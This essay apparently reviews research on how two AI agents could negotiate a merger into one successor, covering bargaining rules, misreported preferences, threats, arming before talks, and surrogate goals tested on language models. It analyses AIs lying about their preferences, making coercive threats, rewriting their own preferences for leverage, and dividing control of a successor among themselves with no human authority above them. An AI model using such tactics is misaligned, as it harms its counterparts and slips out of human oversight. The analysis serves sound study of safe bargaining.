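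The researchers then let one group misreport, either by overstating its size or by subtracting part of the other group's scores from its own to cancel the other group's influence. Both tricks produced a model that the misreporting group preferred, even though all scores were on a common scale. Sun and colleagues also prove that a group that places some value on even its least favourite answer can always gain by understating that value, unless it has to pay for its influence.

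When the researchers charged each group for the loss it caused the other, honest reporting became the best strategy in every case they tested. A and B would find such charges hard to use. Each payment has to go to an outsider, because if B received A's payment, B would have a reason to misreport to increase it. The two would therefore have to give away part of what they save by merging.

Methods that charge participants nothing have a different drawback. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that with one existing training method, a single strategic participant can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the participant claims to care strongly about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about. They also prove that any method under which lying never benefits the liar achieves,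 in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit for k participants, which is half for two parties.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit, under extra assumptions, by taking the median of the participants' preferences on each feature. The gain from lying shrinks as each participant supplies more data, and if the number of participants grows too, the model approaches the best one. This helps little with two parties, because the median of two numbers is their midpoint, which either party can move by exaggerating.

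Another approach is to ignore how strongly people feel. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study methods that count only which of two answers each participant would choose. Participants then gain nothing by exaggerating how strongly they feel, and no common scale is needed. One such method picks a participant at random and follows that participant's preferences throughout. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce this lottery's average effect.

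The drawback is that the agents can no longer trade what they care about less for what they care about more. In the earlier example with two decisions, equal weights gave each agent 10 units of utility because each got its way on the decision it cared about more. If only the direction of their preferences counts, the two decisions look alike, and a lottery gives each agent an expected total of 6 units.

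Weights can also reward honesty when someone can check the reports. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a navigation service that asks drivers about traffic and trains a model on their replies. Drivers may exaggerate to gain influence, so the service compares their reports with road sensors and raises or lowers each driver's weight accordingly. Hao and Duan prove that honesty is then each driver's best strategy. A can't check B's reports this way, because no sensor measures how much B wants a library.

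Some reports may not reflect real preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from two research datasets of human ratings, and the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

A and B would not need reports if they could read each other's goals directly, as Dai suggested. Researchers cannot yet do this reliably with current AI models. Gatlen doubted the merger in *AI 2027* because an AI's values may be too entangled with the rest of its network to extract, and that doubt applies here too. To set weights, A would also need to know the rate at which B trades one outcome for another, not just B's general goals. More advanced AIs may be better at both reading each other and hiding things.

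### Rules that do not depend on units

Some bargaining rules avoid the problem of units. Under the Nash rule, if B doubles its numbers, its gain over the fallback doubles for every possible division. The product of the two agents' gains therefore doubles too, and the same division still maximizes it. In the running example, the agents still divide the resource equally. The weight on A's utility that corresponds to this outcome automatically rises from one half to two thirds, which cancels the doubling.

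This answers the objection about units well, but it does not remove every reason to misreport. Doubling B's numbers does not change its attitude to risk, which still affects the division under the Nash rule. In the earlier example, A and B divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. A's utility is the square root of its share, and B's is the fourth root of its own. The fourth root makes B more cautious, and the Nash rule gives it one third. If B could pass off its utility as a square root too, it would get half.

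The Nash rule also depends on what each agent would get without a deal. An agent with a better fallback gets a larger share, so A has a strong reason to overstate its fallback, although it has no reason to argue about units.

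## Fixing what happens if talks fail

The Nash rule calculates a division from the two agents' fallbacks, so A and B must agree on the fallbacks before they can use it. If the talks succeed, nobody finds out what would have happened without a deal, so each agent can offer the forecast that suits it.

### Four candidates

One possible fallback is the status quo. Suppose A now uses 16% of the resource and B uses 36%, giving them utilities of 0.4 and 0.6, while the rest lies idle. An advantage of this fallback is that both agents can check these figures. But the status quo may not survive failed talks, because either agent could then seize the idle part.

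Another candidate for the fallback is the outcome when each agent does what is best for itself, given what the other is doing. Here both would race for the idle part and waste most of the resource. We assume this best-response fallback gives each agent the 0.3 used so far in the running example.

A and B could also forecast a war and, as Slepnev suggested, settle on its likely result without fighting. Suppose A would win with probability 0.6, and the fighting would destroy three quarters of the resource. The winner would get the remaining quarter, which has a utility of 0.5, so A's expected utility is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and B's is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

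The last candidate is the worst that each agent can threaten. A threat is an action an agent would take only because the prospect of it improves its terms. Suppose A could destroy everything B would have without a deal, without losing anything itself, and B could do nothing similar to A. B's fallback is then 0, and A's is still 0.3.

The Nash rule gives a different division for each candidate:

| Fallback | A's fallback utility | B's fallback utility | A's share | A's weight |
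|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Best responses | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Forecast of war | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| A's worst threat | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The resource, the utility functions and the rule are the same in every row, yet A's share ranges from 39% to 62%. B will argue for using the status quo as the outcome if talks fail, and A will argue for using its threat. A would be equally well off in the race and in the war, but it prefers to use the war as that outcome because the war is worse for B.

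The last row uses the x that maximises (√x − 0.3) × √(1 − x), which is 0.62. Compared with an even split, A's utility rises from 0.71 to 0.79 and B's falls from 0.71 to 0.62. A gains 0.49 over its fallback and B gains 0.62. The Nash weights are inversely proportional to these gains, so A's weight is 0.62/(0.49 + 0.62), or 0.56. A has destroyed nothing and never will after the merger, but the successor will keep favouring A's goals for as long as it runs.

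Slepnev described the same effect in a LessWrong discussion about merging with an AI that wants only paperclips. If a war against the paperclip AI would destroy resources worth X, Slepnev wrote, it is better to merge and spend half of X on paperclips. Someone objected that this gives the paperclip AI a reason to arm itself. Slepnev replied that the AI wouldn't need to build anything, because the negotiators would already account for what each side would lose in an arms race or a war. If the paperclip AI had a button that could destroy half of the other side's utility, the merged AI would make paperclips a higher priority. In the running example, a button that halves B's fallback from 0.3 to 0.15 raises A's share to 56%.

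### Choosing threats first

John Nash published the Nash rule in 1950 for cases where the fallback is given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), he extended it to cases where the parties can choose what to threaten. Kalai and Kalai describe the resulting game in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011). Each player first picks a threat, which is what it will do if there is no deal. The two threats determine the fallback, and the players then apply the Nash rule using that fallback. Since both know this, each picks the threat that leads to the best final terms for itself.

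Suppose that B can also destroy everything A would have without a deal. Each agent decides whether to threaten this, and A's share depends on both decisions:

| | B does not threaten | B threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not threaten** | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| **A threatens** | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Whatever B does, A gets 12 percentage points more by threatening, and the same is true of B. Both therefore threaten, and if the talks succeed, they get the same even split as if neither had. But the threats lower the fallback from (0.3, 0.3) to (0, 0), so A and B both get nothing if the talks break down over a misunderstanding.

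A threat can improve a party's terms even if carrying it out would hurt that party. Suppose only A can threaten, and destroying B's holdings would lower A's fallback from 0.3 to 0.2. The Nash rule still gives A 58% of the resource. If the fallbacks start equal, A improves its terms with any threat that would hurt B more than A. If talks failed, A would rather not carry out a threat that hurts itself, so this result depends on A being able to bind itself in advance.

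The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten included this ability to commit in their definition of variable threats, which Kalai and Kalai (2011) quote in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*. Threats are variable if each player can choose a retaliatory strategy and commit to using it if the talks fail, and fixed if the situation determines what the players get without a deal. An AI that can show another AI its code may be unusually good at making such commitments. The transparency that lets A and B trust a merger would also make their threats more believable.

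Commitment may matter less when the parties will keep meeting. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) study players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem than in Nash's original one-off game. A merger happens only once, but two agents that fail to merge will continue to coexist, so the repeated game may describe their fallback fairly well.

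### The coco value

Threats are easiest to analyse when the parties can pay each other and value every dollar equally. Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Call them Rosa and Carl. Each day they choose between the airport, which has 80 customers, and the beach, which has 200. Rosa makes $3 per customer and Carl makes $1, and if they go to the same place they share the customers equally. The table gives Rosa's profit and then Carl's:

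| | Carl at the airport | Carl at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Rosa at the airport** | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
| **Rosa at the beach** | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

Each vendor does better at the beach whatever the other does, so without a deal both go there and earn $400 between them. They would earn $680 if Rosa took the beach and Carl the airport, but Carl will not accept that without compensation. If they cannot pay each other, the Nash rule has them toss a coin each day for the beach, which gives Rosa an average of $420 and Carl $140. If they can, they earn the full $680 and split the $280 gain over no deal equally. Rosa pays Carl $160, which leaves her with $440 and him with $240.

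Kalai and Kalai call this pair of payoffs the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. They calculate it by splitting the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each vendor receives half of the total profit, so they have the same interests and can earn at most $340 each. In the competitive part, each vendor receives half of the difference between their profits, so one's gain is the other's loss. Rosa tries to finish as far ahead of Carl as possible, and Carl tries to stop her. Both go to the beach, where Rosa is $200 ahead, so her half is $100 and Carl's is −$100. Adding the two parts gives Rosa $440 and Carl $240.

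The vendors never play the competitive part, but it determines how much the weaker player pays the stronger. Here the best threats are what Rosa and Carl would do anyway, but with other options they might not be. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a LessWrong post by Diffractor, gives the example of an option that one side doesn't care about and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. Under the coco value, having that option is worth $500 to the first side.

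Suppose Rosa could do $1,000 of damage to Carl's business at no cost to herself. She would finish $1,200 ahead in the competitive part instead of $200, so her half would rise by $500. The coco value would become $940 for Rosa and −$260 for Carl. Carl would sell hot dogs at the airport for a profit of $80 and hand Rosa $340. He would lose $260 on the day, but he would lose $900 if he refused and she carried out the threat.

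Diffractor points out that parties who expect to divide their gains this way have a reason to invent ever nastier ways of hurting each other, even if they never use them. Resources spent inventing them would be wasted, whereas the $500 only moves from one party to the other.

Kalai and Kalai show that several leading theories of bargaining with threats agree once players can make side payments. Under any rule that treats the two players alike, they earn the largest possible total and split the gain over the fallback equally. Two parties who can pay each other therefore have little reason to argue about the rule, and they argue about the fallback instead. The result holds only for two players who can make binding agreements and who value money in direct proportion to its amount. A and B have square-root utilities, so their case requires Nash's more general game.

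### Whether to count threats nobody would carry out

Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value from five conditions. The players earn the largest possible total. A player whose payoff is larger than the other's in every case gets the larger value. Adding a fixed sum to a player's payoffs adds the same sum to that player's value. A new option that only mixes existing ones changes nothing. Having more options never makes a player worse off. Kalai and Kalai consider this last condition natural for an arbitrator, because the players can earn more together if they are not punished for revealing what they can do.

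Diffractor thinks the last condition is the one to drop, and sketches how it leads to the coco value. Suppose A's only action is its most damaging one. If B had a button that gave both of them their coco payoffs, B could do no better than press it. If A then regains its other actions, it cannot do worse, by the last condition. Removing B's button changes nothing, because B could already get the same result by mixing its other options. A must therefore get at least its coco value, and since the same reasoning applies to B, each gets exactly that.

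Diffractor objects to the step in which A gets its other actions back. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If that driver gains a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that they take turns swerving, so the extra option makes the driver worse off. Similarly, one might pay a lot to someone who can't avoid doing harm, but be unwilling to pay someone who could just as easily do something else.

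Diffractor therefore proposes the best-response fallback, in which each side does what it would actually choose if talks failed. If B threatens something it would not want to do after talks had failed, it does so only because it expects A to give in. If talks sometimes failed, B would start to wish it had committed to something else. In the running example, if destroying B's holdings would lower A's utility at all, A's best response is not to do it, and the fallback returns to 0.3 each. If it would leave A's utility unchanged, A is indifferent, and best responses do not determine the fallback.

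Diffractor acknowledges that there is often more than one pair of best responses. In chicken, the first driver swerves and the second goes straight in one pair, and they do the reverse in another. Each driver wants the fallback to be the pair in which the other swerves. If they could follow a shared random signal, as cars do at traffic lights, a range of fallbacks would be possible. The drivers would then have to bargain over the fallback before they could bargain over the terms.

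A commenter on the post argued that threats can be part of a sensible plan. An agent that can choose its whole policy in advance may get the best results by committing to drive straight, even if driving straight would be a bad idea once the talks had failed. The commenter also noted that a best-response fallback gives agents a reason to change their preferences before the talks. If A rewrote itself to enjoy harming B, harming B would become its best response.

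The same commenter suggested using whatever really happens when talks fail. Each party can then expect a deal to leave it better off than a breakdown would. But, as the commenter saw, parties who always agree never observe a breakdown. People who negotiate often could learn from the deals that fell through, but A and B can merge only once, so they would have to rely on other agents' failures, which may not resemble their own.

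### Whether power should count at all

Some people object to any division that depends on who can hurt whom. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that dividing things according to threat advantage is not a conception of justice. He was responding to a lecture by another philosopher, Richard Braithwaite, about two neighbours, Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter, who have the same free hour each evening and can hear each other through the wall. Matthew would rather have both of them play at once than have silence, while Luke would rather have silence, so Matthew can bear a breakdown in talks better than Luke can. Braithwaite calculated that a fair arrangement would give Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

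Rawls thought this showed a mistake, because the calculation started from Matthew's advantage whether or not that advantage was fair. In Rawls's theory, people choose principles without knowing their place in society, so nobody can use a strong position to get better terms. An agent that did not know whether it would be A or B would have no reason to reward A's threat. An even split gives it a utility of 0.71 in either case. The split under the threat gives it 0.79 as A or 0.62 as B, an average of 0.70 if the two utilities are on the same scale.

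Kalai and Kalai also count fairness among the principles behind the coco value. In their account, a fair settlement compensates the player with greater strategic strength, whereas Rawls wanted to remove that strength from the calculation.

A similar disagreement came up on LessWrong when Dai discussed how an AI could represent a group of people. Dai suggested building one AI for each member, with that member's goals, and setting a date on which a lottery would pick one of the AIs to take over. Until then, the AIs could negotiate something better, with help enforcing their agreements. With two members, the fallback is an even chance of total control. This is worth 0.5 each to A and B, and the Nash rule then gives each half of the resource. Dai proposed to deal with extortion by treating any outcome worse than the lottery as equal to it, so that threatening one would gain nothing.

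One reader thought that even this relied too much on bargaining. They thought it should be possible to combine preferences directly, and more fairly, by ignoring how powerful their owners are. Another objected that members who had worked hard for power and status would be unlikely to give them up for an equal lottery ticket. Dai answered that how much power each member should have was a mostly separate question, and that the scheme could start from an unequal distribution.

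The complaint about powerful members is hard to answer when nobody can force them to take part. They would refuse to join, just as A refused an even split in the earlier example, where it could get 64% of the resource alone. This is a good argument for respecting a strong party's own fallback.

The fact that nobody signs for less than their fallback is a much weaker argument for rewarding threats. In the running example, A's own fallback is 0.3 whether or not it can harm B, so any share above 9% leaves A better off than no deal. The threat lowers the smallest share B will accept from 9% to almost nothing. A does not need 62% to be better off signing, and it would sign for 50% unless it had committed itself to holding out for more. B can therefore accept the point about fallbacks and still reject A's claim to the extra 12 points.

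In practice, it is harder to separate actions that improve A's prospects if talks fail from actions that worsen B's. A stronger army does both if the talks end in war, and A can always say it built the army for defence.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

Experiments with people show how closely the agreed terms follow the fallbacks. In most of them, two people divide a fixed sum of money, and each receives a known amount if they fail to agree. Standard theory predicts that people who value every pound equally will split the gain from agreeing evenly. Each extra pound in a player's own fallback then adds 50 pence to that player's share, and each extra pound in the other player's fallback takes 50 pence away. Lowering the other player's fallback by a pound therefore helps a player as much as raising their own by a pound, and the sizes of the two effects, measured in pounds, should add up to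 1.

In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) review the earlier evidence, including their own 2013 experiment, in which they drew each player's fallback at random from between 5% and 45% of the total. In some pairs, both players made a single demand at the same time and got their fallbacks if the demands added up to more than the total. Other pairs could exchange offers freely until time ran out. The combined effect of the two fallbacks on the split was about 0.4 with single demands and about 0.6 with free offers. Players used their advantages only about half as much as the theory predicts.

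Other studies that Anbarci and Feltovich review had similar results. One found about three quarters of the predicted response, and another found between 48% and 88%, depending on the measure. In a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, many pairs split the money equally, even though some players could have had far more by refusing. The theory rules this out. But bargaining face to face and having to sign a joint record of the deal may have made the players reluctant to look greedy.

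Anbarci and Feltovich suspected that players might ignore an advantage they had received by luck, so in the later experiment they made people earn their fallbacks. They recruited 176 people at the University of Aberdeen, mostly students, who bargained in pairs over £10. Before each negotiation, both players spent five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers, and each string added 15 pence to a player's fallback. One member of each pair got shorter strings, without being told, and usually earned more. In about a quarter of the pairs, one player's fallback exceeded £5, so an equal split would have given that player less than the fallback.

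| Combined effect of the two fallbacks (theory predicts 1) | Single demands | Free offers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fallback above half | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| One fallback above half | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Earning the fallback does not seem to have made much difference, although the two experiments differ in other ways too. Equal splits were much more common when neither fallback exceeded half. They made up 54% of agreements between players who made single demands and 42% of those between players who exchanged offers, compared with 5% and 8% when one fallback exceeded half. When players exchanged offers and one fallback exceeded half, the response was close enough to the full prediction that Anbarci and Feltovich could not rule out that players were exploiting their position completely.

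For a merger, this suggests that an obvious equal split protects the weaker party unless the stronger one could get more than half on its own. If A and B responded to fallbacks as the players who exchanged offers did, and neither fallback was above half, A's threat would raise its share from 50% to about 58% instead of 62%. But how much an equal split appeals to the parties depends on what they think they are splitting. Anbarci and Feltovich conjecture that if players received their fallbacks first and then bargained over the rest, they would split the rest equally, as the theory predicts. The stronger party therefore has reason to describe the talks as dividing only what is left after the fallbacks, and the weaker party has reason to describe them as dividing the whole resource. An AI might not be influenced by how the talks are described.

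Nobody in these experiments could threaten to reduce another player's fallback, which depended only on luck or work. People may resist a threat more strongly than they resist an unlucky draw. The experiments do show that players sometimes end up with their fallbacks. Even among players who could exchange offers freely, 20% of pairs failed to agree, although every pair had something to gain from a deal. If A and B had followed Nash's game and made their threats as damaging as possible, such a failure would leave both with nothing.

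### Company mergers

When one company buys another, professionals negotiate over large sums, and the shareholders of the company being bought (the target) have a clear fallback, which is to keep their shares. Ahern (2012), in *Bargaining power and industry dependence in mergers*, found that the average target gains only modestly more in dollars than the buyer, although researchers had widely believed that targets capture most of the gains. The target's part of the gain varies from deal to deal. Ahern found that the target's scarcity, measured by its market power, and how much the firms' industries depend on each other as customers and suppliers help explain this variation. Both findings fit the bargaining account, since a buyer with few other companies to choose from has a poor fallback.

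The public price of an acquisition usually follows a long private negotiation. Tingting Liu and Micah Officer collected the private bids in 1,324 acquisitions between 1994 and 2016 and summarised the results in *Inside the Black Box of Private Merger Negotiations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). The price changed during the private talks in more than 80% of the deals, by an average of 9%. It changed after the first public bid in only 11%.

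Liu and Officer tested whether bids follow the target's fallback by looking at targets that announced earnings during private talks. The market did not know about the bids, so a jump in the share price around the announcement almost certainly reflected the earnings. After good news, a 1% rise in the target's market value went with a rise of about 0.8% in the private bid. This may be close to a full response, because if a buyer has offered $125 for a company worth $100 and the company's value rises by $1, adding that dollar to the offer raises it by 0.8%.

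But good earnings also make the target more valuable to the buyer, so the better fallback may not be the only reason for the higher bid. Liu and Officer also found no matching fall in bids after bad news, although the target's fallback had become worse. They conclude that buyers cannot negotiate the price down. A formula that splits the gain over the fallback does not predict this result, which suggests that an existing offer becomes a new minimum.

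A rival buyer also improves the target's fallback. Liu and Officer examined auctions that began when a company other than the eventual winner approached the target. The premium over the target's market value was 23% higher in the first public bid than in the first private one.

These findings concern cases where the law protects what each side keeps if talks fail. A buyer can walk away, but it cannot threaten to burn down the target's factories, and shareholders who refuse an offer still own a working company. Two AIs with no authority above them would have no such protection unless they built it into the way they bargain.

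## Limiting what threats can buy

If threats improve a party's terms, two agents that expect to merge have reason to prepare for a fight first. Even if they never use their weapons, the effort of building them leaves the successor with less. How much the agents waste depends partly on the rule they expect to use to divide the gains.

### Arming before the talks

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two agents who claim the same land. Each divides its effort between making guns and working the land, and they cannot make an enforceable contract to limit guns. The guns determine each agent's chance of winning a war for all the land, and therefore its fallback. They also shrink what the agents can share, because effort spent on guns produces nothing else. The agents then divide the land by a rule that both expected from the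 start. "Guns" can also stand for legal costs before a trial or lobbying before a political deal.

The running example fits this model with one change. Let A's utility be the square root of its share of the resource times the fraction of its effort left for work, and likewise for B. If neither makes guns, the utilities are the same as before. Let each agent's chance of winning a war equal its share of all the guns. With equal guns, each agent has an even chance of winning everything, which it values as much as a guaranteed quarter of the resource. Both would therefore accept any split that gives each at least a quarter.

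Anbarci and colleagues compare several rules. One gives both agents the same gain over their fallbacks. Another, the equal-sacrifice rule, starts from each agent's best possible deal, the one that leaves the other with only its fallback. It then makes both agents give up the same amount of utility compared with that best deal. In the example, A and B arm equally and split the resource evenly under every rule, so the rules differ only in how much effort they waste:

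| What A and B expect | Effort each spends on guns | Each agent's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice | 27% | 0.60 |
| Nash rule | 35% | 0.57 |
| Equal gains | 45% | 0.52 |
| War | 50% | 0.35 |

If neither made any guns, each would have a utility of 0.71.

Under equal gains, an extra gun raises A's fallback and lowers B's, and both changes increase A's share. The gun also reduces the total gain, but B bears part of that loss. Under equal sacrifice, guns affect the division only through the best deals. A stronger A can demand more in its best deal. But A would already have three quarters of the resource in that deal, and a little more is worth only 0.58 times as much to A then as it would be if A had one quarter. A also lowers its own best deal by working less, and B does not share that loss under this rule.

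Anbarci and colleagues prove that equal sacrifice wastes less than equal gains for any two identical agents, given standard assumptions about production and war. They left the Nash rule out of the proof because it is hard to compare algebraically, but in simulations it behaved much like a rule that lies between the other two. In simulations of unequal agents, equal sacrifice was still best for both unless the agents were very different or the disputed land mattered little. In those cases, there was sometimes no rule that was best for both, since one agent could prefer a more wasteful rule that gave it a larger share.

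This result has two limitations for a merger. First, the agents must agree on the rule before they arm, and an agent that turns out to be good at arming will want to reopen the question. Second, equal sacrifice compares A's loss of utility with B's. In the model, both agents measure utility in units of output, but A and B have no common scale, so choosing this rule would revive the argument over units.

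Large gains from agreement can remove any incentive to arm. In *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017) add trade to a similar model. Two identical countries dispute a resource such as oil or water. Each turns its share into a different product, and they can trade only if they avoid war. If the products are different enough, half the resource with trade is worth more to each country than all of it without trade.

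When the gains from trade are large, equal sacrifice, equal gains, or both can lead to peace with no guns. Under equal sacrifice, each country's best deal can then be the division it would choose freely, because it wants a partner with something to sell, so a larger army doesn't improve that deal. The Nash rule always leads to some arming, so it does worse than the other two. When the gains from trade are small, all three rules lead to arming, and equal sacrifice is again best.

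Two agents that care most about different decisions, as in the earlier example, also have large gains to share, while agents that compete for the same scarce resource have more reason to arm themselves.

Slepnev replied to the worry about arms races that AIs would take the expected outcome of a race into account without running it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) similarly suggests replacing a war over territory with a lottery at the same odds. In the arming example, A and B could forecast that they would arm equally, split the resource evenly and make no guns. Each would have a utility of 0.71, which is higher than under any rule in the table.

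This reply drops the assumption that the agents cannot make an enforceable agreement about guns. Such an agreement is plausible if they can inspect each other throughout the talks. Without inspection, disarmament is fragile, because in this example a single gun wins the war against an unarmed side. Basing the terms on how an arms race would turn out also rewards the ability to arm. An agent that could make guns cheaply would get better terms without making any, so agents would still have reason to develop that ability before they meet.

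### A rule that ignores threats

A and B could instead choose a rule under which threats gain little or nothing. Imagine that Alice and Bob can pay each other and value every dollar equally, and that only Bob has a choice of actions:

| Bob's action | Alice gets | Bob gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for Bob | $20 | $41 | $61 |
| Best for both together | $70 | $30 | $100 |
| Harmful | −$100 | $40 | −$60 |

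Under the coco value, Bob threatens the harmful action. The best joint action is worth $160 more in total than the threatened one, and each of them gets half of that gain, which leaves Bob with $120 and Alice with −$20. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* proposes a best-response fallback, in which Bob would do what is best for himself if talks failed. The gain is then only $39, and splitting it equally leaves Bob with $60.50 and Alice with $39.50.

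This is much better for Alice, but a small change in Bob's preferences can make the result jump. If the harmful action were worth $41.01 to Bob instead of $40, it would be his honest best response, and his payoff would rise from $60.50 to about $120.50. An agent that can rewrite its own preferences could make such a change just before the talks.

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. Under it, Alice pays Bob just enough to take the action that is best for the two of them combined, given that he can secure $41 by himself. That action gives him $30 and she adds $11.01, so Bob ends up with $41.01 and Alice with $58.99. If the harmful action were worth $41.01 to Bob, she would have to pay him only one cent more.

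Diffractor's derivation of this result is easiest to follow without the extra cent. It starts with a Bob who can only take the best joint action or press a button that gives Alice $59 and himself $41. Alice is sure of at least $59 and Bob of at least $41. These amounts add up to the full $100, so each must get exactly that much.

Bob now gets a device that can destroy any amount of either person's money at no cost. If threatening to use it is to gain him nothing, the outcome must stay the same. Adding Bob's other two actions doesn't change the outcome either, because he could already produce their results by pressing the button and destroying some money.

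Finally, without the button and the device, Bob has fewer options, so he should not do better than before, but he can still get $41 by himself. He must therefore get exactly $41, which leaves $59 for Alice.

When both parties can act, a hypothetical coin toss decides who moves first. The first mover chooses an action and gives the other party the minimum needed for it to cooperate with that action. The second mover then proposes the best joint plan, guarantees the first mover the same amount as before, and keeps the rest. The ROSE value is the average over the two orders.

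In the earlier hot-dog vendor example, Rosa would go to the beach if she moved first. Carl could then earn $100 by joining her or $80 at the airport, so she would pay him $20 to go to the airport. Of the $680 total, she would keep $580 and Carl would get $100. If Carl moved first, he would go to the beach and pay Rosa $60 to go to the airport, keeping $140. Rosa would then propose the best joint plan, guarantee Carl his $140 and keep $540. On average, Rosa gets $560 and Carl gets $120.

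| | Coco value: Rosa, Carl | ROSE value: Rosa, Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Neither can damage the other | $440, $240 | $560, $120 |
| Rosa can do $1,000 of damage | $940, −$260 | $560, $120 |

The ROSE value completely protects Carl from the damage, but without that threat he would do better under the coco value. Ignoring threats doesn't necessarily favour the weaker party. Rosa earns more per customer, and the ROSE value lets her keep most of that advantage.

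To get this protection, Diffractor gives up the condition that more options never make a player worse off. An extra option still can't hurt the first mover, but it can hurt the second. A might therefore do better by hiding an ability that would benefit both agents.

A version of the ROSE value also exists for agents like A and B, who have no money to exchange. Like equal sacrifice, it starts from each agent's best possible deal. It selects a point where both agents fall equally short of their best deals, after each shortfall is multiplied by that agent's weight at that point. A and B therefore don't have to agree on a scale separately, although on some frontiers more than one point qualifies.

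With fallbacks of 0.3 each, this version splits the resource evenly. If A can threaten to reduce B's fallback to 0, A's share rises to 55%, compared with 62% under the Nash rule. This version helps much less in the arming example, where each agent would still put 34.5% of its effort into guns, compared with 35.4% under the Nash rule. The agents' fallbacks are higher there, and changing a fallback affects the best deals more when the fallback is higher.

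### Three difficulties for the ROSE value

The damage that Rosa threatened would have hurt Carl wherever he went. Diffractor points out that a conditional threat, which punishes only some choices, can still benefit the agent who makes it. If Rosa moves first and threatens to hurt Carl only if he comes to the beach, his best alternative falls from $100 to the $80 he earns at the airport. She no longer has to pay him $20 to go there. Averaged over the two orders in which they can move, the ROSE value rises to $570 for Rosa and falls to $110 for Carl.

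Rosa gains $10, and she would gain no more by threatening $1 million of damage. Diffractor says that, in general, conditional threats are rewarded in proportion to what the threatener gets out of them, not to the harm they would do. This weakens the incentive to invent nastier threats, but agents still have some reason to invent threats.

A rule that gives people only what they could get alone may also fail to reward useful work. In one reader's example, Bob, a baker, has already made bread that he can either give to Alice or throw away. He would earn nothing by throwing it away, so the ROSE value has Alice pay him one cent, even though the ingredients cost him $1.

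The reader suggested that Bob phone Alice before he bakes. He can still save his dollar then, so she has to offer $1.01. If she has only an even chance of wanting bread and pays only when she does, the price becomes $2.02. Agreeing in advance can therefore solve the problem, but only if the parties know each other in time. An AI might spend years developing something that is useless to it alone but valuable to a successor. If it met its partner only afterwards, it would get little for the work.

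The ROSE value also assumes that the second mover makes its best reply. The commenter who defended threats as part of a sensible plan imagined agents that choose their whole policy in advance, and such agents need not make the best reply. Carl could commit to working at the beach unless Rosa pays him $250 to go to the airport. If she believes him, she is better off paying, because she would keep $350 instead of earning $300 beside him at the beach.

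Rosa could respond by committing even earlier to ignore such demands, and Carl could try to commit before that. Diffractor recognises this regress and stops it at the first step, where nobody is yet trying to extort anyone, but two real agents might not stop there. Diffractor also points out that two drivers playing chicken will crash if both refuse to give in to threats and each regards the other's refusal to swerve as a threat.

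### Making threats harmless

A and B could try to make threats harmless when someone carries them out, instead of preventing threats from benefiting whoever makes them. In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed one way to do this, called a surrogate goal. This is an extra goal that people give to an AI acting for them, so that others will threaten it instead of something the people really care about.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business leaves the local market. The business's owner could make their AI care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs the same and is just as likely to work. But if the AI refuses and the rival carries out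 this threat, the owner loses nothing.

A surrogate goal can work without anyone knowing who has the stronger position, and it leaves the rival no worse off. But the rival must believe that the AI really cares about the burned money. The rival also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat to the harmful one if both work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the AI slightly less likely to give in to the harmful threat, although this could cause trouble if the rival does not know about the surrogate goal.

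They used 101 scenarios to test whether language models could behave this way. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money that the rumours would have cost it. The researchers measured how often each model gave in to the ordinary threat and tried to make it give in equally often to the surrogate one.

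Simply telling the model about the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a three-step method both worked much better. In the three-step method, the model checks for a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and answers the translation in a new conversation that does not mention surrogate goals.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the probability that a model would act to save the money by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. For fine-tuned models, the change was about 9 points. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and the scenarios were simple, letting them only give in or refuse. The experiment shows that the behaviour is possible, but it did not test the models against opponents who could look for weaknesses.

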